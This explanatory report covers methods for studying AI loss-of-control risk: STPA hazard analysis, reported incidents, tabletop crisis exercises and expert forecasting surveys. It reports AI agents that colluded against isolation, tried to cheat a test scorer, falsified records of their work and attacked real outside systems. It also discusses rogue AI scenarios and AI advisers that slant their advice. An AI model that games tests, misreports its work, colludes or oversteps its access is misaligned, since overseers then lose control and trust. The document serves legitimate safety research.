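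STPA has four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for ways each command could be unsafe, and finally works out why that might happen. The table applies the last two steps to an order to shut down an AI agent.

| What goes wrong with the order | Possible reason |
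|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when they should | The company depends on the agent and can't face losing it |
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | Staff don't realise that the agent is keeping a dangerous machine stable |
| It comes at the wrong time | A warning waits in a queue until the damage is done |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Managers restart the agent before anyone has found the fault |

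In December 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applied the method to an invented intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chat messages for bomb threats. It also lists general ways control could fail. In one, an AI refuses an order because it correctly sees that obeying would be dangerous, so the people in charge have lost control even though the AI is doing what its designers wanted. In another, officials relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, though they may just have been lucky.

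In a later study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) imagined a typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write its code. They gave the company safeguards similar to those that real companies describe in public, then applied STPA and two related methods.

In one of the analysts' scenarios, the safety team orders the agent to stop only after the agent has done the damage. The team may have recognised the problem in time but needed approval to act, or the warning may have reached them late. In either case, speeding up the response would help more than checking that the off-switch works.

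The safeguards could also weaken gradually. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and have more and more code to review. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. Meanwhile the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, which then become the standard for judging its later work. Carlucci and colleagues also found that in their published rules, the companies name someone who can expand the use of an AI system before an audit but nobody who can restrict it, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has that power.

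The researchers lacked the companies' internal records, so they didn't rank these problems or give them probabilities. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same methods might find different problems. One of the methods also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it can't properly describe an AI that deliberately evades its safeguards.

These studies are better at finding weaknesses in a particular organisation than at judging whether AI could take over the world. Carlucci and colleagues analyse losses to the developer, such as losing control of its code, but an AI would have to do much more to gain power over society. The intelligence agency study also left out groups of interacting AI agents, which became important a few months later.

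### Evidence from real incidents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

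They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had done it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the cheat they already had would have worked.

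Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others tried to falsify records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. STPA can help explain how a faulty test and a shared service that didn't keep its users apart made the incident possible. The falsified records are harder to analyse with methods that assume everyone is trying to make the safeguards work.

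In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to misread evidence that their targets were real.

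Anthropic had first treated the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, behaved much the same when there was stronger evidence that the situation was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. The same caution applies to any investigation that relies on an AI's written reasoning, including METR's.

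The two investigations provide some evidence on the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out. Given an opportunity, some AI agents have attacked outside systems to complete a task, and in the OpenAI case they also cooperated without permission and tampered with records. But the main motive METR found was beating a test, and Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the assigned task in its own cases. Neither investigation showed that agents were trying to gain lasting power over people or could have kept it.

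Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could next hide a lasting operation inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. If the company then handed them most of its work, and governments and armies came to depend on its systems, the agents could seize power.

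Cotra's comparison covers the agents' number, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, but she has no scale for measuring 50%. There is also much less evidence for the later steps in her account than for the first. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found cooperation and concealment useful. That would make their motives less sinister, though an agent with a sufficiently ambitious task might also find power useful for completing it.

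Apollo's degrees give less cause for alarm, since an incident that causes less than $1.4 billion of damage counts only as a deviation. But the degrees measure damage, and an incident that causes little damage can still reveal dangerous behaviour. Stix and colleagues themselves say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from automated research with the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model can therefore behave badly enough to cause a serious incident even when its research abilities pose a low risk of catastrophe.

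Analysts can't tell from these incidents how often AI behaves this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs involved in its four cases, but in most of the other transcripts the AI may never have had the same opportunity. When Anthropic recreated one situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those models stated, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not apply to real situations. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that misbehaviour this serious was possible.

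Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The team had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation of its own cases, lasting at least eight weeks.

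According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations into whether training encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in different circumstances. The second question matters especially for judging takeover risk, because agents that stop after beating a test are much less dangerous than ones that would keep going.

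## What is learnt by putting officials through a simulated crisis?

METR's investigators studied the Hugging Face attack after it was over, when they could read the agents' messages. A government facing a larger attack would have to act before it knew who or what was responsible. Tabletop exercises put officials in that position, while researchers watch what the officials ask for, argue about and overlook.

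### A rogue AI in two hours

RAND runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". Its researchers expect governments to make much of their AI policy in response to crises, because nobody can predict how the technology's effects will appear. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and says RAND ran the exercises 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios.

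One of the nine scenarios, Robot Insurgency, is about loss of control. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four runs of it, beginning in spring 2025. The exercise lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who don't have to prepare. They play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

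In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Intelligence agencies can't tell who is responsible. An expert briefs the group and answers questions, then the group debates what to recommend to the president.

The second turn takes place a week later. Participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The group has to advise the president again and reconsider its earlier advice.

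### What the participants asked for

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

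The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn about who was responsible for the crisis might ruin the response needed in the second. Participants therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications.

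They thought the government lacked three things it would need. The first was a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, work out where it came from and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Most of the people who could do this are employed by AI companies, and the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence. The second was backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. The third was a plan for finding compromised machines and switching them off.

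Participants found it hard to plan how to switch the machines off. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how it would affect the people who relied on them. Some suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, because an AI system might disable a software one. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups considered what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many doubted that any response could work well once the agents had spread so far.

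### From notes to findings

A notetaker recorded each discussion, including needs that participants only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the exercises then compared the notes from the four runs and sorted them into key issues, capabilities the government might develop, and "playbooks", meaning plans for particular kinds of emergency.

Smith and colleagues usually say how many groups raised a point, but not how many people agreed with it. All four groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines, while only one pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications. Both points appear in the same numbered list of capabilities, so a reader who reads only the headings could mistake one group's idea for a consensus.

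Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of a single official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Having so few officials makes the results a weaker guide to how a real cabinet would behave, though it matters little if the aim is to collect ideas.

The scenario's design also partly explains why participants focused on finding the culprit, since it withheld the attacker's identity and asked how they would deal with not knowing it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because it gives a reason to set up a channel for communicating with China about rogue AI before any crisis, as participants suggested.

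### Other crises in the same format

RAND Europe ran exercises of this kind in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (July 2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download.

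Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary security problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a crisis. They couldn't test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risk. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had promoted. They lost what influence they had in the second turn, because a government can pressure a company it funds but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Among other things, the officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, and funding contracts that require developers to share information.

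An earlier RAND study had found some of the same gaps without running a game. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. They warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write procedures for escalating warnings and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. Two of the researchers, Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, also worked on the European exercises, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

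Another scenario, Two Moonshots, is about rivalry between states. Predd, Chessen and Smith describe six runs of it in a separate *Infinite Potential* report (2025). Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already achieved this and asks for government support.

Participants' advice in this scenario depended on what they believed about AI. Those who thought that the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even if these bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise couldn't show which group was right, but it identified the belief that divided them, which other researchers can investigate.

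Participants also proposed measures that could concentrate power. They often suggested helping AI companies with capital, looser energy rules and access to sensitive government data. If officials also bypass procedures, this help could give one company and a few officials the kind of exclusive access that *AI-enabled coups* warns about. Participants who see China as the main danger may not notice that they are weakening checks on power at home.

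The crisis in a scenario strongly influences what participants ask for. In a third *Infinite Potential* report (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues describe ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' top priority was better surveillance for biological threats. If RAND had tested only that scenario, the government might have concluded that it should prepare for advanced AI mainly by monitoring diseases.

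Requests that recur in very different crises are more useful than those made in only one. Groups in the rogue agents, FlowGPT and Chinese moonshot scenarios all wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI for itself. But RAND designed all three scenarios, and each left participants short of technical information, which may be why they all wanted this.

### A longer game about AI races

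In RAND's two-turn exercises, everyone is on the same side and the second turn follows a prepared script. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2017, teams compete and their choices change the story. Typically two teams play governments and two play technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game lasts four to five hours, and attempts to make it much shorter have failed.

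In each turn, every team chooses up to two political actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then works out all the results together, sometimes by rolling a die. The research follows a fixed "technology tree", in which each advance makes others possible. The tree ends with AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

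Three facilitators reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report several recurring patterns:

- Teams stole one another's models and research secrets, and the victims often discovered this only near the end.
- Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private.
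- The teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner deploying its AI.
- Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

These games left the facilitators more worried about war and more willing to accept China winning the race, particularly if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

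Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this could reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and point out that the East India Company once achieved great dominance. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, perhaps partly because the game moves in turns. If a turn represented a year, for example, two companies ten months apart could get there in the same turn, even though ten months might be a decisive lead in reality.

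The same three people helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the study, so a pattern that recurs in 43 games may partly reflect their expectations. They had written records for only 17 of the games. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even American players struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

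In 2019 the game's designers set its pace of AI progress faster than they thought likely, partly to challenge players' expectations. Actual progress was closer to the game's pace than to their own estimate.

### Is there an exercise about a coup?

No published exercise appears to simulate a small group using AI to seize power in its own country, although somebody may have run one privately. The closest known example is a set of five exercises about an authoritarian president, which didn't involve AI. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran them in 2024 with 175 participants. According to an excerpt in the forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, the participants included former governors, cabinet members, generals, business executives and activists. They played members of Congress, judges, police, state governments, the news media, the cabinet and the military.

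An AI-enabled coup exercise would need a similarly broad range of participants. RAND's participants advise the president and assume that he wants to protect the country. If the president is seizing power, advising him well makes the problem worse, and the important decisions belong to people other than his advisers. For example, if a president ordered an AI company to remove the legal limits from the software that controls military robots, the exercise could show whether the company's engineers know whom to tell, whether a general may refuse the update, and how long a court would take to rule. A team secretly playing the plotters would show which of these obstacles they try to get around first.

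### How much a game can establish

Exercises are good at revealing gaps. If a dozen experienced people can't say who has the authority to switch off a city's driverless cars, that gap is worth fixing even if a rogue AI never attacks, because an ordinary hacker might. The finding still needs checking, since there may be a plan that none of the participants knew about. Exercises can also bring out options that people would otherwise neglect, such as talking to a rival government before a crisis.

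Simulated crises can't show how likely a real one is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw people substantially change their beliefs about AI during Intelligence Rising, a game whose stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks. A person who has spent an afternoon trying to prevent a disaster may find it easier to believe in, without having learnt anything new about its probability. Forecasters who use such games, as the AI Futures Project did for *AI 2027*, face the same problem.

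The designer also decides in advance the most disputed question, which is whether uncontrolled AI agents could spread around the world. Robot Insurgency tells participants that they have. Laboratory tests and feasibility studies, such as RAND's work on extinction, are better suited to investigating whether real agents could do this. Because nobody plays the agents, the exercise also can't show whether a proposed defence would stop them.

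The small number of groups limits how far the results generalise, even when the groups agree. If all four groups ask for the same thing, the share of similar groups that would ask for it could still be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would be closer to an experiment, because it could show whether that ability changes people's decisions. But separating that effect from differences between the participants would take many more runs, and senior officials have little time to spare.

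### AI models as players

AI players can repeat a game hundreds of times in a few hours. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system that lets AI models, people or a mixture of both carry out any stage of a game, from writing the scenario to analysing the results. One of its first test cases was an exercise about an AI incident.

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran an exercise about a Taiwan crisis for members of two congressional committees. The members defended American transport networks against Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, including ports, railways and logistics software. Red Kraken attacked West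 Coast ports first, then moved towards software that the American team had left undefended.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* presents its exercise as showing how effectively an AI agent can imitate Beijing, and recommends that Congress use similar agents to test draft laws. The exercise shows that the agent could find undefended targets. It provides much less evidence that Chinese commanders would choose the same ones, since CSIS didn't compare the agent's moves with those of human China experts playing the same game.

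The National Security Institute at George Mason University asked experts to judge its AI player. In November 2025 it had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), Wolfe reports that the AI combined military, legal, economic and media pressure convincingly enough to divide the allies. But specialists on Russia found it too rational, because it never made a direct nuclear threat or took the kind of personal, disproportionate risk they associated with the Kremlin. It also rarely explained why it chose one move over another.

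The AI's restraint came partly from its instructions. The institute's prompt penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in more detail than Vladimir Putin's personality. An official who treated that restraint as evidence about Russia would partly be learning about the institute's assumptions instead.

Small changes in a game's design can also have a large effect. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a game in which AI models led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the analysts gave one side new nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

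League and Dawson had expected escalation, partly because Kenneth Payne had found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. They suspect that a game's goals may matter more than any aggressive tendency in the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed in letting the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered. *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game at the National Security Institute, about a crisis over Taiwan, in which human players escalated while the AI played defensively.

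Running one model a thousand times measures precisely how that model plays, but the results still include whatever biases it has. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. It seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the game. A model playing a rogue AI might follow the plots of science fiction in the same way, since it has no history to repeat.

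Human players have biases too. League and Dawson point out that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. The two analysts also think AI players are worth studying for their own sake, because real leaders may increasingly make decisions with AI advice. Studying AI advisers would be especially useful for understanding takeover. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its power by advising officials who trust it. An exercise could give officials an AI adviser that subtly slants its recommendations, and record whether they notice, how long it takes them, and what they have handed over by then.

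## What do experts say when asked for probabilities?

Researchers can ask people who study AI to estimate the probability of a crisis, in a form that makes the answers comparable and records the reasons for them. Researchers can't calculate this probability from past takeovers, because there have been none, and tabletop exercises don't measure it.

Two large studies published in 2026 asked experts for probabilities. One asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks over five years. The other asked a standing panel about a much deadlier catastrophe, over periods ending as late as 2100.

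### How 272 experts compared 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three anonymous rounds. The team recruited participants by emailing people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public sign-up form and contacting professional networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people who were emailed or nominated, 163 completed the survey.

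The panelists came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Almost half worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The study also shares people with other work in this field. Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the comparison of surveillance systems described earlier, was on the panel, and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations is one of the study's many authors.

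In September 2025 each expert answered alone and could explain their reasoning in comments. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. One expert raised their estimates for AI races after reading comments that traced severe harms to companies cutting corners on safety. Experts also saw AI-written summaries of the comments, but could read the originals too.

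Experts rated only the risks in their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If an expert gave 15 points to catastrophic harm, for example, that meant a 15% chance of catastrophe.

They did this for two policy scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

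### The five-year estimates

The table gives the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 for five of the risks.

| Risk | Experts in that field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
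| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI capabilities such as hacking, deception and weapons design, whether caused by a criminal, a misaligned AI or an accident. "Misalignment", the closest of the 24 risks to AI takeover, covers AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users, including by seeking power. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

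The ranking is less certain than such precise figures make it seem. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and it covers only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues also report averages instead of medians, so a few very worried experts can raise a figure considerably. The experts disagreed most about how probable the worst outcomes were.

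Specialists may worry most about their own subject. As a partial check, the researchers asked everyone, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. About 24% chose power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 27%.

Pragmatic mitigations reduce the figure for power centralization by about two fifths and the one for competitive dynamics by more than half. These reductions don't show what any particular policy would achieve, because the researchers described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing system. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a spending figure.

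Experts also judged who should deal with each risk, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. One expert objected that calling regulators responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes. Power centralization raises a further difficulty, because company executives and officials are both the most able to prevent it and the most likely to gain from it.

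The press coverage shows how easily readers can misunderstand an average probability. The study found that experts, on average, gave about a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) ended "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", wording that presents the average probability as a share of experts. Experts could average 20% by all answering 20%, in which case none of them would think a catastrophe more likely than not.

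### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. The table shows the top two levels for three of them.

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Democracy | Democratic institutions break down and an authoritarian takeover follows | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in |

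MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible. An AI failure that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in the United States in 2005.

Some experts' comments show how low this financial threshold can be. One treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI-assisted scams had already passed that level. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the loss would count as catastrophic even if AI made society better off overall. The same expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which falls between the two levels because the researchers raised the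 catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test.

The threshold for political harm is much higher. A coup that ended democracy in one country would count as severe harm, and as catastrophic only if the new regime could no longer be removed or democracy collapsed everywhere. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths than to one million. But their definition of power centralization also includes an unfair distribution of wealth, so an expert could choose the top level with only wealth in mind. The 18% therefore can't be read as the probability of a coup, or the 17% for misalignment as the probability of an AI takeover.

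The study's main policy argument is that under many systems for managing risk, such as those for dams, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable. This argument is strong if the experts had a million deaths in mind. But if many were thinking of $100 billion in losses, a government might reasonably compare the risk with those of hurricanes and recessions, which it already accepts.

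### Why the 24 figures can't be added

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chances for those 18 add up to at least 180%, which cannot be a probability.

The total is too high because it counts the same event several times. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases an AI that pursues its own goals, and the AI designs a virus that kills two million people. Experts on competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities could all have included that disaster in their estimates.

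The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap, which the researchers didn't ask about. If all 24 were different descriptions of the same disaster, the chance would be about 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. If 18 were unrelated and had exactly a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues think the risks are probably related, which makes the second calculation a poor guide, but they give no overall figure.

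### A panel that looks further ahead

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has been answering regular surveys since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys. Unlike a Delphi panel, LEAP mostly forecasts events that can be checked later, so its organisers can find out who was right.

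The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The main question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold.

Forecasters gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's answers. Its overall forecasts, which assume neither scenario, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

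| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is 12.5 times as high. When probabilities are this low, a small change in either one can change the ratio a lot. If the median for slow progress by 2030 had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio for 2030 would also have been five.

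These aren't probabilities of takeover either. They wouldn't cover an AI system seizing power and leaving most people alive, or a committee using obedient AI to rule forever. They would cover an accident that killed enough people, even if the AI involved had no aims of its own.

Experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

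An earlier LEAP result shows how combining these forecasts with the probability of rapid progress can go wrong. In 2025 the institute reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report after a commenter noticed the problem and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, took it up. *Introducing LEAP* now gives the figures as predicted shares, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

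### Does rapid progress cause the extra risk?

Forecasters put the risk by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. A world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways that also affect the risk, so the forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from American politics. Voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad after the election. A forecaster who expects a weaker economy if the Democrats win would then be right, even if their victory did not harm the economy.

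An arms race could have the same effect on forecasts about AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race between the United States and China. AI progress is rapid in 90% of worlds with an arms race and 10% of worlds without one, and slow in the rest. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 5.5% with an arms race and 0.5% without one, however fast AI progresses.

In this invented case, 90% of the worlds with rapid progress have an arms race, so their risk is 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 5%. Only 10% of the worlds with slow progress have one, so their risk is 1%. These risks exactly match the experts' figures for 2050, even though speed itself has no effect. Slowing AI would reduce the risk only if it also eased the arms race.

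In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. But the forecasts can't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from speed. Researchers could find out by asking about combinations of speed and other factors, such as rapid progress without an arms race. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could work through them. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

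The same caution applies to the Delphi study's two scenarios. Governments that adopt sensible safeguards may also be more competent and cooperative, and experts may have lowered their estimates partly for that reason.

### Democracies turning authoritarian

LEAP also includes a rare numerical forecast about political power. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that rates how democratic countries are, classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When the question assumes nothing about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040.

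If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight countries will also have turned authoritarian by 2040, for a total of at least four. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert puts the chance of at least five authoritarian countries at 5%. Experts who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly toward less democracy.

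The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the chance of four authoritarian countries with slow progress, so readers can't calculate from it how much rapid progress adds to the danger. The increase may be less than 25 percentage points, because someone whose best guess is two such countries may still see a substantial chance of four.

The forecast covers every route to authoritarian rule, including an elected leader taking over the courts with very little help from AI. It doesn't cover a company coming to dominate a country while elections continue. Even if two of the eight democracies turned authoritarian, the other six could remain democratic, so the outcome would fall well short of the extreme concentration of power that Stead and Hobbs define.

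### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The institute's summary compares all three groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. For experts, that implies roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035.

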